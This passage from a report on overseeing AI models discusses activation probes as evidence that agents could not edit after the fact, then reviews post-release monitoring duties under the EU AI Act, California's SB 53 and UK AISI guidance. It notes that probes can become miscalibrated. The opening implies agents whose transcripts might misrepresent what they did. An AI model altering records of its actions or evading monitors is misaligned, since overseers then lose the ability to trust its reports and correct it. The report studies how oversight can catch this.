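A probe would still have provided evidence that the transcripts couldn't, because the agents could not edit their own activations after the fact. Investigators who preserve the weights can also apply methods that don't exist yet. Losing access to the model ruled out both options.

### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit duty to monitor a system after release. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require the provider of such a system, for instance one that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally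 within 15 days of discovering them.

Both laws focus on performance and incidents, and largely let the company choose how to monitor. Neither mentions probes or activations. A developer can report only the incidents it discovers, so it could meet a duty to report incidents while running a probe whose threshold became miscalibrated two updates ago.

In the UK, official guidance is voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to oversee their systems. AISI wants to help the industry agree on practices that could later become formal standards.
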